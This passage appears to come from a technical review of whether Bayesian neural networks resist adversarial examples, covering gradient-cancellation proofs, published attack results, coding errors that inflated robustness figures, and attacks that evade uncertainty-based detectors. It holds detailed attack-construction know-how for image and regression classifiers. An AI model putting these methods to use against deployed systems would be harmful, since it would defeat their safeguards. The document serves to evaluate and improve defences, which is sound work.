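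The second lemma also proves only that each network has a counterpart with the opposite gradient. It doesn't prove that the weight settings with one gradient have the same total posterior probability as those with the opposite gradient, which is required for the average to vanish.

Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this gap in the journal version, *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*. They call the 2020 result a conjecture and prove it for the narrower case where the manifold is a linear subspace (a flat sheet through the origin).

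### A proof for flat manifolds

The new proof uses Gaussian processes, the limit of Bayesian networks with infinitely wide layers. The posterior mean at $x$ is a weighted sum of kernel values between $x$ and the training inputs, $m(x)=\sum_i c_i K(x,x_i)$, where the $c_i$ do not depend on $x$. Suppose the kernel depends on the inner product, $K(x,x_i)=g(x\cdot x_i)$. In a direction $v$ orthogonal to the subspace, the slope of the mean is

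$$\sum_i c_i\,g'(x\cdot x_i)\,(v\cdot x_i)=0$$

Every term is zero because each training input lies in the subspace, which makes $v\cdot x_i$ zero. The argument also works for kernels that depend on Euclidean distance and for the kernels of wide fully connected networks. It needs no minimum amount of data and covers both classification and regression. Because it concerns the network's output instead of its loss, it avoids the problem with zero loss.

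A symmetry argument gives the same result for fully connected networks of any width, provided that the prior is a Gaussian with the same variance for all first-layer weights. Reversing the sign of the component of a network's first-layer weights that is orthogonal to the subspace changes neither its outputs on the training inputs nor its prior density. The reversal also preserves volume in weight space, so each network and its mirror image, such as networks A and B, count equally in the posterior average. The averaged probability is therefore the same at equal distances on either side of the subspace, so its slope across the subspace is zero there.

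Bortolussi and colleagues stress that only the average of the orthogonal gradient vanishes. Its variance is generally positive, so individual networks remain vulnerable to attack.

The proof applies to few cases because $v$ must be orthogonal to every training input. The direction of a pixel that is black in every image meets this condition, but a large set of varied photographs usually spans all pixel directions, so the theorem covers none. Bortolussi and colleagues expect the cancellation to hold approximately on curved manifolds, because for many kernels only nearby training points affect a prediction, and a smooth manifold is nearly flat at small scales.

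That expectation can fail when the classes lie on separate pieces. Suppose one class fills the line $x_2=0$, with a target output of −1, and the other fills the line $x_2=1$, with a target of +1. Together the lines form a smooth one-dimensional manifold in a plane, so by the 2020 argument the average slope across the first line should be zero. For a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel of length scale $\ell$, it is

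$$\frac{1}{\ell^2}\cdot\frac{1}{e^{1/(2\ell^2)}-1}$$

which is 1.54 when $\ell=1$. Every plausible function has to climb from −1 to +1 between the lines, so upward slopes outweigh downward ones. A prior that allows larger outputs makes no difference. Shortening the length scale to 0.2 reduces the slope to 0.0001, but under such a prior a training point carries almost no information about inputs more than a fraction of a unit away. The prior has to be uninformative for the gradients to cancel, and a network with such a prior generalises poorly.

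The slope of 1.54 is harmless in this example because the average changes sign only halfway between the lines. A classifier can evidently resist small perturbations even when its gradient is not zero.

### From a zero gradient to a defence

A zero gradient at one point also does not determine how the function behaves some distance away. If every plausible network had the logit $4-10x_2^2$, all their gradients would be zero on the line $x_2=0$, but at $x_2=1$ their logits would all be −6 and they would all give the wrong label. PGD often starts from a random point within the perturbation limit. At $x_2=0.1$, the slope would be −2, and PGD would follow it to the error.

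This can happen even under the conditions of the proof for flat manifolds. Take an infinitely wide ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases, and give it two noise-free training points on the line $x_2=0$, with target +1 at $x_1=2$ and target −1 at $x_1=-1$. At a distance $t$ straight off the line from the first point, the posterior mean is

$$m(2,t)=1-\frac{t-2\arctan(t/2)}{2\pi}$$

The slope is zero at $t=0$, but the prediction changes sign at a distance of about 9, which is three times the distance between the training points. The protection against small perturbations is therefore real here. Bortolussi and colleagues plot the orthogonal gradient of a similar Gaussian process and find that it is exactly zero on the manifold but not away from it. How fast the gradient grows depends on the noise level the model assumes.

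The theorem also concerns the mean of the networks' loss gradients, but an attacker should follow the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss. The two are equal on the manifold in the ideal limit, where all networks give the same probability, but after the first step off the manifold they can even point in opposite directions. Suppose again that two networks give the true class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01, and that a small step raises the first logit and lowers the second by the same amount. The mean of the two losses rises, so an attack that follows the mean gradient takes this step. But the first probability rises by more than the second falls, so the averaged prediction becomes more accurate.

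Carbone and colleagues themselves point out that FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient component, so a tiny gradient can still guide an effective attack. Averaging finitely many samples always leaves some gradient. If 250 independent gradients come from a distribution with a mean of zero, their average is about one sixteenth as long as a typical one. For a classifier that averages those same 250 networks, this is the actual gradient, and FGSM takes a full-sized step based on its signs.

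With finite data, the loss is also nonzero at some points on the manifold. Averaging then does not cancel the gradient along the manifold, and the spheres experiment showed that an attacker who stays on the manifold can exploit very rare errors.

### Why a bootstrap ensemble would not help

Carbone and colleagues expect bootstrap ensembles to fail because resampling the training data makes the networks vary along the manifold instead of at right angles to it. They cite the bootstrap's failure in Bekasov and Murray's experiment as support. However, the attack in that experiment stayed on the spheres, so a lack of variation at right angles to them can't explain the failure. Bekasov's explanation is that the bootstrap models all settled near the same minimum, even in directions that the data hardly constrained, and this fits better.

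On a flat manifold, Carbone and colleagues' reasoning is sound if every network starts from the same weights. Each resampled training set lies in the same subspace and provides no information about the orthogonal weights. If the networks start from different random weights, those weights keep their starting values, which are as often positive as negative, and the orthogonal gradients cancel without any Bayesian inference. Carbone and colleagues accept that the posterior is probably not the only ensemble whose orthogonal gradients cancel.

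### Measurements of the gradient

Carbone and colleagues trained BNNs on MNIST and on Fashion MNIST, which contains small images of clothing. Their HMC network had two hidden layers of 1,024 units, about 1.8 million weights, and reached 95% accuracy on MNIST and 89% on Fashion MNIST. They measured the average loss gradient on 1,000 test images from each data set. The gradient shrank as they added posterior samples and levelled off near zero at about 100 samples. This happened faster for HMC than for variational inference.

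Averaging shrinks the random part of any set of gradients, so shrinkage alone is weak evidence for the theory. The level at which the average gradient stops shrinking matters more, and near-zero values there support the theory. But the model has 1.8 million weights, well above the few hundred thousand that Feng and colleagues give as HMC's practical limit, so it is unclear how well the samples represent the posterior.

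A cleaner test uses a flat manifold, the line $x_1=x_2$ in a plane, with targets given by a quadratic function. In the preprint of the journal article, Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022) report the average size of the orthogonal gradient at 70 points on the line. In the table, $\sigma$ is the noise level assumed in the Bayesian model, and SGD is ordinary training by stochastic gradient descent.

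| Hidden units | HMC, σ = 0.4 | HMC, σ = 0.1 | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.056 | 0.113 | 0.434 |
| 64 | 0.061 | 0.054 | 0.261 |
| 512 | 0.013 | 0.048 | 0.123 |

The HMC averages are much smaller than the SGD gradients at every width, as the theorem predicts. Bortolussi and colleagues attribute the downward trend to the networks approaching infinite width. But by the symmetry argument, the exact posterior average is zero at any width if the prior is the same for both coordinates, so the nonzero HMC averages are probably due to sampling error.

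The comparison with SGD does not apply to a MAP estimate. Gradient descent changes first-layer weights only in directions spanned by the training inputs, so the component of the SGD weights orthogonal to those inputs is left over from random initialization. An exact MAP estimate with weight decay would set that component to zero.

### The published attacks

In their main 2020 attack experiment, Carbone and colleagues changed each pixel by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. They computed each gradient from 250 posterior samples and included a control that randomly moved every pixel up or down by 0.1. The table gives the percentage of 500 images that the networks still classified correctly.

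| Network | Random signs | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 85.0 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| MNIST, variational | 95.6 | 93.6 | 93.8 |
| Fashion MNIST, HMC | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.6 |
| Fashion MNIST, variational | 74.4 | 83.4 | 91.6 |

Carbone and colleagues take this to confirm that vanishing gradients make the attacks ineffective. It shows that the attacks were ineffective, but not that the networks were robust. A network's robust accuracy can't be higher than its accuracy under any permitted perturbation, so the first network's robust accuracy is at most the 85.0% it scored under random signs, not 97.0%. PGD should also be at least as strong as FGSM, but it did less damage in three of the four rows. When Feng and colleagues corrected the attack on MNIST, accuracy fell from 97.0% to about 2%, although they used a perturbation of 0.3.

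Carbone and colleagues also trained more than 1,000 BNNs of different designs and compared them with ordinary networks. They measured robustness by how far FGSM moved the predicted probabilities. Robustness fell as accuracy rose among accurate ordinary networks, but it rose with both accuracy and width among HMC networks. Variational networks behaved more like ordinary ones, in that the more accurate ones tended to be less robust.

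Because this study used the same kind of attack, it can't distinguish networks that resist perturbations from networks whose gradients mislead the attacker. It also used different perturbation sizes for the three training methods, so their robustness can't be compared directly.

The later preprint reports weaker protection, especially for variational inference. With perturbations of 0.1 on MNIST, PGD failed on 86.4% of images for HMC, 50.8% for variational inference and 33.4% for SGD. The 2020 figure for a variational network at the same perturbation size was 93.8%. The HMC network was the least accurate on clean images, at 91.4% compared with 98.4% for SGD. On Fashion MNIST, with perturbations of 0.05, PGD failed on 63.9% of images for HMC, 58.1% for variational inference and 41.0% for SGD.

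### Attacks that need no gradient

If the gradient misleads the attacker, an attack that does not use it should do better. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Attacks for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Yuan, Wicker and Laurenti, 2021) tests three alternatives to PGD. Zeroth-order optimisation estimates the gradient from small changes in the averaged prediction. The second method trains an ordinary network to imitate the BNN's predictions and attacks the imitation. The third is a genetic algorithm that starts with random perturbations within the limit. In each of many generations, it keeps the perturbations that most increase the BNN's loss, then combines and mutates them.

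Against HMC networks on MNIST, PGD left accuracy at about 95%, but the genetic algorithm found adversarial inputs for up to 40% of the images on which gradient attacks had failed. On Fashion MNIST, the genetic algorithm improved on PGD by up to 30%. The imitation attack also beat PGD against HMC on MNIST, even though it never queried the BNN while searching for a perturbation.

These results show that many adversarial inputs existed where PGD had found none. Yuan and colleagues note that the HMC networks still held up better than ordinary networks usually do. But a genetic algorithm searches 784 pixel values inefficiently, so the remaining accuracy is only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

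PGD worked better against cruder approximations to the posterior. SWAG fits a Gaussian to the weights visited during ordinary training, and on MNIST PGD reduced the accuracy of SWAG networks to about 10%, the level of guessing. On Fashion MNIST, PGD was the strongest attack against every method except HMC. Gradient cancellation in the better posteriors could explain this pattern, but so could a numerical fault that mainly affected the HMC networks.

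### Whether the journal version answers the criticism

The journal article replaces the conjecture with a proof for flat manifolds. It also adds the Carlini and Wagner attack, which is another gradient method, and zeroth-order optimisation, which did much less damage to BNNs than to ordinary networks. This result is weak evidence of robustness, because Yuan and colleagues had found the same attack no better than PGD against HMC on MNIST, where the genetic algorithm did far more damage.

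The article does not cite or answer Feng and colleagues. The journal accepted it in March 2024, so Bortolussi and colleagues may not have seen the criticism in time. They also link to different code from what Feng and colleagues examined, so it may not contain the same programming errors. However, their FGSM attack still follows the mean of the networks' gradients instead of the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss, a choice that Feng and colleagues had identified as one source of the inflated figures. Feng and colleagues do not dispute the theory in the infinite limit, but they found no sign of the predicted robustness in the finite networks they tested.

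## The case against: attacks that target the posterior's uncertainty

Several groups reported in 2017 and 2018 that a Bayesian network's uncertainty reveals an attack even when the attack changes the network's label. The objection is that the network computes its uncertainty and its label from the same outputs, so an attacker can follow the gradient of both. Attacks built this way defeated most of the detectors, and Feng and colleagues later traced some of the most encouraging results to programming errors.

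### The early reports of detection

Li and Gal (2017), in *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences*, attacked networks trained with dropout and found that predictive entropy could distinguish the altered images from ordinary ones, though they added that adversarial inputs needed much more research. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, built a detector on the same idea, which runs an image through a dropout network 50 times and measures how much the class probabilities vary. It also estimates how densely training images surround that image in the network's last hidden layer. Together, the two measures achieved detection scores of 92.6 on MNIST and 85.5 on CIFAR-10, where 50 means guessing.

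One of their results already pointed to a weakness. They ran two versions of a many-step gradient attack, one that stopped as soon as the label changed and one that continued well beyond that. On CIFAR-10, the dropout uncertainty rose for 83.4% of images after the short attack but for only 4.0% after the long one. The combined detector still detected the long attack, with a score of 95.4, because the density estimate fell for nearly every image.

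*Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning* (Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae, 2017) compared four approximations to the posterior on MNIST. For all four, uncertainty increased with the size of the perturbation, much as it did with random noise, and the researchers concluded that uncertainty could be used to detect adversarial examples. They tried only one attack, FGSM, which takes a single step and so cannot continue past the boundary as the long attack did.

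The most ambitious test, in Smith and Gal's *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018), used photographs of cats and dogs. Smith and Gal took a network trained on other photographs and added dropout just before a new final layer, leaving the earlier layers deterministic. Against a many-step attack that changed pixel values by up to 5 out of 255, mutual information had a detection score of 72.8 and predictive entropy a score of 7.1. The entropy score was far below 50 because the network was nearly always more confident about attacked images than about ordinary ones. Smith and Gal therefore argued for using mutual information. On this data set, the attack changed 90.0% of labels with dropout on and 75.7% with it off, contrary to their claim that dropout networks are harder to attack than deterministic ones.

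### Why a confident error looks certain

The same work explains why such detectors are easy to defeat. The proof about ideal Bayesian networks used the fact that mutual information can't exceed predictive entropy. An attack that makes the averaged prediction confident lowers predictive entropy, and therefore the upper bound on mutual information, without having to compute mutual information.

If the average over the posterior gives the wrong class a probability of $1-\eta$, and there are $C$ classes, then

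$$I(y;w\mid x,D)\;\le\;-\eta\log\eta-(1-\eta)\log(1-\eta)+\eta\log(C-1)$$

With ten classes, the right-hand side is 0.078 nats at $\eta=0.01$ and 0.010 nats at $\eta=0.001$. The plausible networks also have to mostly agree, because when the wrong class's average probability is 0.99, at most 2% of the posterior can give that class a probability below one half.

An attacker who can push the average far enough therefore doesn't need to attack the uncertainty separately, which probably explains what happened to Feinman and colleagues' long attack. How far the attacker can push the average depends on the posterior. On the spheres, the attack could not raise the MCMC average above 55.8% for the wrong class, and the uncertainty stayed close to its maximum.

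### Fooling every dropout network at once

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors, including the dropout detector of Feinman and colleagues. It used Carlini and Wagner's own attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that makes the target class's logit the largest. When the attack was not adapted to evade it, the dropout detector caught 75% of the adversarial images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

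Carlini and Wagner first tried to evade the detector by treating "adversarial" as an additional class and attacking the combined classifier. The new class's logit exceeds all others whenever the uncertainty is above the threshold. The detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. They explain that gradient descent performed poorly because the uncertainty is computed from probabilities while the rest of their objective uses logits, so no single weighting worked for both.

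They then dropped the uncertainty from the objective. They fixed $K$ random choices of which units to switch off, which gives $K$ ordinary networks with logits $Z_1,\dots,Z_K$, and minimised

$$\sum_{j=1}^{K}\max\Bigl(\max_{i\ne t}Z_j(x')_i-Z_j(x')_t,\;-\kappa\Bigr)$$

along with the size of the perturbation. Each term falls until network $j$ prefers the target class $t$ by a margin of $\kappa$, and then stays constant. If $K$ is large enough, an input that fools all $K$ networks will fool nearly every other dropout network too. The outputs then hardly vary, and the detector accepts the input. This succeeded 98% of the time.

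Dropout did force the attacker to make larger changes to the image. On MNIST, the average Euclidean distance between the original and adversarial images rose from 2.05 to 3.68, which is close to the point where people notice the change. On CIFAR-10 it rose about fivefold to 1.1, which is still invisible. Carlini and Wagner called dropout the only one of the ten defences that they had not completely broken. They argue that because the attacker doesn't know which units will be off when the detector runs, the attack has to work on networks the attacker has never seen. This also helped the attack transfer between models trained on different data. Adversarial MNIST images made for one model fooled a second model 90% of the time, and 98% of the time when the perturbations were 15% larger.

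### High confidence and no added uncertainty

Dropout is a crude approximation, so these failures might say little about Bayesian uncertainty in general. Gaussian processes are a better test, because their uncertainty comes from a formula instead of a handful of random samples. (For classification the formula is still an approximation, but a much closer one.)

Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017), in *How Wrong Am I?*, attacked Gaussian process classifiers on four two-class tasks: two pairs of MNIST digits, spam, and malware hidden in PDF files. They rejected any input whose predicted mean or variance fell outside the range that held 95% of ordinary test inputs. They wrote that even untuned thresholds rejected adversarial examples in many scenarios. The rule worked well on spam, gave mixed results for ones against nines, and worked poorly for threes against eights and for malware. Carlini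 and Wagner's attack remained hard to detect. None of the attacks was designed to evade the rule, and they left adaptive attackers to later research.

A year later the same four researchers studied such an attacker. Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, wrote the attack as a constrained optimisation problem:

$$\begin{aligned}\min_{\delta}\quad&\|\delta\|_2\\ \text{subject to}\quad&\text{confidence}(x+\delta)>0.95\\ &\text{uncertainty}(x+\delta)\le\text{uncertainty}(x)\end{aligned}$$

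Confidence here is the probability the model assigns to the wrong class, and uncertainty is the variance of the Gaussian process. The second constraint keeps the altered input's uncertainty no higher than the original's. The attack therefore does not depend on the detector's threshold, because any threshold that accepts the original also accepts the altered input.

They solved this problem for classifiers trained on 750 examples each, drawn from spam data or from pairs of MNIST or Fashion MNIST classes. Every attack succeeded, although the confidence often ended at about 0.948, just short of the target. The uncertainty constraint required little or no extra change to the inputs. For ones against nines, the average change per pixel was 0.053 with or without the constraint. For threes against eights, it was 0.030 with the constraint and 0.029 without. For spam, the change per feature was 0.008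 with the constraint and 0.006 without.

It makes sense that these attacks take little effort against a Gaussian process, because its variance depends on how an input compares with the training inputs and hardly at all on their labels. An altered digit that is still close to many training digits in pixel distance has a low variance, whichever class the mean prediction favours. The variance can therefore help identify unfamiliar inputs, but not misclassified inputs that resemble the training data.

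Grosse and colleagues then tested the same inputs on BNNs that had not been used in the attack. The BNNs misclassified many of them, often with high confidence and low uncertainty. Inputs made with Carlini and Wagner's attack on an ordinary network fooled the BNNs less often, and the BNNs usually gave high uncertainty for those that did. They conclude that such uncertainty measures cannot serve as a defence. That is a strong conclusion to draw from two-class problems with 750 training examples, and they report the transfer results only as histograms, without the rate at which inputs passed a fixed threshold. The transfer results do show that an attacker can find inputs on which a BNN is confidently wrong without access to its posterior.

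### Errors in the favourable experiments

By 2024 many papers assumed that BNNs were robust. Feng and colleagues checked the published code behind three sets of favourable results and found errors in the code for all three.

All three applied the softmax function twice. A deterministic network usually passes its logits to an attack program, which converts them to probabilities with a softmax. A BNN has to average probabilities, so it has already applied the softmax. If the program applies it again, a ten-class network that gives the correct class a probability of 1 appears to give it only $e/(e+9)$, or 0.23. If the network gives a wrong class a probability of 1, the correct class appears to get 0.085 instead of 0. The loss that the attack tries to raise therefore stays between 1.46 and 2.46, while the true loss has no upper limit. Feng and colleagues say that this weakens the attack. But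 the effect should be smaller for attacks that use only the sign of the gradient, and with two classes the second softmax doesn't change any signs.

Rounding can stop an attack. The BNNs that Carbone and colleagues tested alongside the cancellation theorem had very large logits. If the correct logit is 200 above the others, the other classes have probabilities of about $10^{-87}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient is then exactly zero, and FGSM returns the original image. Feng and colleagues found zero gradients for a large share of the images. They divided the logits by 100 while constructing the attack, then tested the resulting images on the original network. In the example above, this reduces the gap to 2 and restores a usable gradient.

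FGSM may have left many images unchanged, while the random changes altered every image. This would explain why the HMC network in the original experiment was more accurate after FGSM than after random changes of the same size.

The same code averaged the gradients of the networks' losses instead of taking the gradient of the loss on their averaged prediction. A two-class example shows how this weakens the attack. Three networks each give the true class a probability of 0.9, and the attacker can choose between two perturbations.

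| Perturbation | True-class probabilities | Average of the losses | Loss of the average | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruins one network | 0.9, 0.9, 0.000000001 | 6.98 | 0.51 | Correct |
| Lowers all three | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.92 | Wrong |

Maximizing the average of the losses selects the first perturbation, which leaves the label correct, while maximizing the loss of the averaged prediction selects the second, which changes it. Carlini and Wagner also summed losses, but theirs give the attacker no further gain once a network is wrong by the chosen margin. Rawat and colleagues published the correct gradient for the averaged prediction in 2017.

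With these errors corrected, the MNIST accuracies of Carbone and colleagues' networks changed as follows.

| Network and attack | Reported accuracy (%) | Corrected accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HMC, FGSM | 96.0 | 11.62 |
| HMC, PGD | 97.0 | 2.19 |
| Variational, FGSM | 93.6 | 51.45 |
| Variational, PGD | 93.8 | 0.07 |

The two columns are not quite comparable, because the original experiment allowed changes of 0.1 per pixel and the corrected one allowed 0.3. The larger perturbation must account for some of the fall, but the table does not show how much. It does show that the HMC network has no protection at 0.3, the usual perturbation size for MNIST.

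In the cats-and-dogs experiment, two other faults probably mattered more than the double softmax. Smith and Gal's network contained batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations by their average and spread. After training, a network should use fixed values for these, but this one recalculated them for each batch. Clean, noisy and attacked images went through in separate batches, so the uncertainty for an image could depend on the other images in its batch. The code also limited the noisy images to pixel values between 0 and 1, although the scale ran to 255. This erased most of their content and made them nearly identical, and the network had very little epistemic uncertainty about them.

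The test treated the noisy images as ordinary ones, so accepting them counted as correct. As a rough illustration, if half of the ordinary images were noisy, and all of the noisy ones had lower mutual information than every attacked image, an overall score of 72.8 would correspond to 45.6 on the clean images, slightly worse than guessing.

Feng and colleagues plot accuracy against the share of images rejected instead of giving a corrected score on the same scale. After the corrections, the curve is flat or falling, so rejecting the most uncertain images did not remove the attacked ones. Mutual information did no better than predictive entropy. The researchers also built a stronger attack for this network, which first makes it misclassify images with dropout off and then takes 40 steps to lower the uncertainty with dropout on. This attack reduced accuracy to 2%.

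The third case was a training penalty that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2021 to make BNNs more robust. They tested it by attacking one randomly chosen network instead of the average, with a step size thousands of times larger than the allowed perturbation. At a perturbation of 0.16 on MNIST, correcting the test lowered the accuracy under PGD from 11.4% to 4.2%.

### New tests of accuracy

Feng and colleagues also trained their own BNNs, because errors in old experiments don't prove that BNNs are fragile. They used HMC, Monte Carlo dropout, Gaussian variational inference over the weights, and function-space variational inference, a newer method that fits a distribution over the network's outputs instead of its weights. The attacker knew the model and could sample from its posterior. Each attack step used 10 samples, and the final prediction averaged 100. The table gives the accuracy in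 per cent after 40 steps of PGD, with perturbations of 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for Fashion MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Network | MNIST | Fashion MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.57 | 6.73 | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.52 | 5.37 | 4.23 |
| Variational, weights | 0.64 | 5.50 | 5.25 |
| Variational, function space | 0.60 | 5.45 | 5.18 |
| Deterministic | 1.10 | 8.02 | 4.74 |

All of these accuracies are below the 10% expected from guessing. The deterministic network is slightly more accurate on two of the three data sets, but the differences are too small to matter. Before the attack, HMC and the deterministic network were both about 99.3% accurate on MNIST.

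The perturbations are large enough to break any ordinary network, so the table cannot show whether averaging helps against smaller ones. Feng and colleagues also tested smaller perturbations and reported no marked advantage for BNNs. At these sizes, the results varied considerably with random seeds and training settings, so a comparison between one BNN and one ordinary network could favour either.

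### New tests of detection

To test detection, Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images. They rejected the most uncertain images, from 0% to 99% of the total in steps of 1%, measured the accuracy on the remaining images at each step, and averaged the results. If the network is right on every clean image and wrong on every attacked one, the accuracy is 50% before any rejection. A detector that rejects at random keeps it at 50%, for a score of 50. Once half the images have been rejected, a perfect detector has removed all the attacked ones, while the worst possible detector has removed all the clean ones.

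They give the perfect score as 87.5 and the worst as 12.5, assuming that accuracy changes in a straight line between these points. It actually follows a curve. When a perfect detector has rejected a share $r$ of the images, its accuracy is $0.5/(1-r)$ until $r$ reaches one half, and 1 after that. The average is

$$\int_0^{0.5}\frac{0.5}{1-r}\,dr+0.5=0.5\ln 2+0.5\approx 0.847$$

so the best score is about 84.7 and, by the same reasoning, the worst is about 15.3. The correction makes the low scores in their results look even worse.

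Their strongest attack, PGD+, uses 40 steps of PGD to change the label and then 40 more to lower the predictive entropy, keeping the image within the permitted distance of the original throughout.

| Network | MNIST, PGD | MNIST, PGD+ | Fashion MNIST, PGD+ | CIFAR-10, PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 63.2 | 60.2 | 41.3 | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 24.6 | 27.3 | 28.9 | 19.7 |
| Variational, weights | 35.3 | 20.3 | 24.9 | 19.9 |
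| Variational, function space | 38.8 | 17.5 | 24.2 | 20.1 |

The three cheaper approximations are much worse than random. Their uncertainty is lower on attacked images than on clean ones, so a threshold mostly removes images that the network would have classified correctly. Ordinary PGD is enough to cause this, although it does not target the uncertainty at all. It continues for its full 40 steps and keeps raising the confidence in the wrong label, as the long attack of Feinman and colleagues did. FGSM leads to the opposite conclusion, with scores from 75 to 89 on MNIST. (Scores can exceed 84.7 when the attack fails on some images.)

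HMC on MNIST is an exception to Feng and colleagues' claim that all methods fail and come close to the minimum score. It keeps a score of 60.2 under the strongest attack, while every other method falls below 30, so its uncertainty is still weakly informative. They acknowledge in their discussion that HMC was more robust than the approximations on these measures, but they leave this out of their headline conclusion. On Fashion MNIST, HMC is again the best of the four, but its score of 41.3 is worse than rejecting at random.

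There are also reasons to doubt the 60.2. To save memory, Feng and colleagues trained the HMC network on 10,000 images, and a smaller training set leaves a wider posterior. If the other networks trained on all 60,000, part of HMC's advantage may come from its smaller training set. They discarded the first 100 samples and kept the next 100, with 20 steps of size 0.001 between samples, so it is unclear how much of the posterior the chain explored. They also report the HMC network's accuracy as about 96% in one place and 99.26% in another. An attack that used more than 10 samples per step might have lowered the score further. The network had about 100,000 weights, and Feng and colleagues leave open how larger HMC networks would behave.

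The same paper also tests inputs that belong to no class the network knows, a task at which BNNs usually do well. The test sets mix MNIST digits with pictures of clothing, or CIFAR-10 photographs with house numbers, and the attack uses PGD to lower the network's uncertainty about the foreign images. No label for these images is correct, so a good detector should reject them first. Without an attack, the scores were between 75 and 84, close to perfect. Under attack, HMC fell to 47.2 on MNIST and the other methods fell to between 15.5 and 20.0. On CIFAR-10, all three approximations scored about 15.3, the lowest possible score, because the networks were less uncertain about nearly every slightly altered house number than about the CIFAR-10 photographs.

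### Rewriting the whole prediction

PGD+ pursues the wrong label and the low uncertainty one after the other. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, let the attacker specify the whole prediction in advance. The attacker chooses a target distribution $\pi_A(y)$ and looks for an input $x'$ within the permitted distance whose posterior predictive is as close to it as possible. Closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match. The gradient that the attacker needs is

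$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_A}\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}_{w\mid D}\bigl[\nabla_{x'}\,p(y\mid x',w)\bigr]}{\mathbb{E}_{w\mid D}\bigl[p(y\mid x',w)\bigr]}\right]$$

For a classifier, if the target puts all its probability on one wrong class, this becomes the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss for that class, so the standard attack is a special case. A uniform target makes the network as uncertain as possible, which causes a system with an uncertainty threshold to refuse an ordinary input.

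The formula contains a ratio of two averages over the posterior. Estimating each average from a few samples gives a biased ratio, even though the two estimates are unbiased. Arce and colleagues remove this bias with multilevel Monte Carlo, which estimates the effect of adding more samples and corrects for it. The attacker only needs to be able to draw samples, so the method works with both MCMC and variational inference.

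Most of their tests concern regression, where the model predicts a number. One test uses a BNN with three hidden units to predict wine quality from 11 chemical measurements, with posterior samples from the No-U-Turn Sampler, a form of HMC. The attacker aimed for a prediction with twice the original mean and four times the variance. A perturbation of 0.7 in Euclidean distance raised the predicted probability that the quality exceeds 7.5 from nearly zero to more than 0.9. The table shows the KL divergence from a target of the same kind for linear models at three perturbation sizes.

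| Data set | No attack | 0.2 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 20.0 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| Heating load of buildings | 31.5 | 24.4 | 15.8 |
| California house prices | 4.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The attacks moved every prediction towards its target, but none reached it. In a two-variable example with ten training points, Arce and colleagues could not quadruple the variance at an input surrounded by data, because that would have required moving the input well outside the training data, where epistemic uncertainty is higher.

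These regression results are less informative about the weaknesses of BNNs than the image results are. An altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so a new label is an error. A wine with different chemical measurements may really differ in quality, so a model that changes its prediction may be correct. In that case, the attack consists of falsifying the measurements, and no classifier or posterior can detect false measurements that describe a plausible wine.

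The classification test by Arce and colleagues is closer to the detection problem. They trained a variational BNN with two hidden layers of ten units on MNIST, then measured its predictive entropy on digits and on images of letters. Before the attack, entropy was low for digits and high for letters. They then perturbed the images by 0.5 in Euclidean distance to raise the entropy of the digits and lower that of the letters. Spread evenly over 784 pixels, that is 0.018 per pixel, much less than the 0.3 that Feng and colleagues allowed. Raising the digits' entropy made it almost useless for telling them apart from letters. Lowering the letters' entropy was harder, but a perturbation of 0.5 was nearly enough to remove the difference.

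It is therefore easier to make this network uncertain about a familiar input than confident about an unfamiliar one. If a system refuses to answer when it is uncertain, an attacker needs smaller changes to stop it from answering than to cause a confident error. However, the network is tiny and its posterior is variational, so the result may not carry over to HMC.

Arce and colleagues also tested attackers with incomplete knowledge of the wine model. The attackers tried to raise a wine's expected market value, computed from its predicted quality, from about 1.4 to 3. With a perturbation of 0.5, an attacker who knew the data but not the network's architecture did almost as well as one who knew everything. An attacker with a third of the data missed the target by 0.73, and one who knew only the seven most informative measurements missed it by 0.43. Keeping the posterior secret is therefore weak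 protection, which agrees with the transfer results of Carlini and Wagner and of Grosse and colleagues.

### Rules for testing a Bayesian network

Feng and colleagues drew up seven rules from the errors they had found, most of which would have prevented a specific mistake. Among other things, they recommend attacking the loss of the averaged prediction rather than the average of the losses, and removing the softmax from the attack program if the network already applies one. They also recommend fixing the normalisation layers at their training values, but leaving dropout on if the network uses it to make predictions. Finally, they recommend watching the gradients throughout the attack, because the gradients should never vanish.

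The other three rules concern attacks that fail. If a network appears robust, evaluators should increase the perturbation until it breaks, and look for misleading gradients if that takes an implausibly large change. If it still doesn't break, they should attack a deterministic network with weights taken from the posterior, or a few fixed samples of the weights. If PGD fails, they should use a stronger standard set of attacks such as AutoAttack, which includes one that needs no gradient. Finally, they should design the attack for the whole system, so if a detector uses uncertainty, the attack should target that uncertainty too.

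By these rules, the HMC score of 60.2 on MNIST is not yet evidence of partial robustness. It is the only result in the study that survived the strongest attack, and the natural next step would have been to attack it with more posterior samples, more steps or a gradient-free search. Feng and colleagues did not run AutoAttack because gradient attacks had already broken every network's accuracy, but that reason doesn't apply to HMC's uncertainty.

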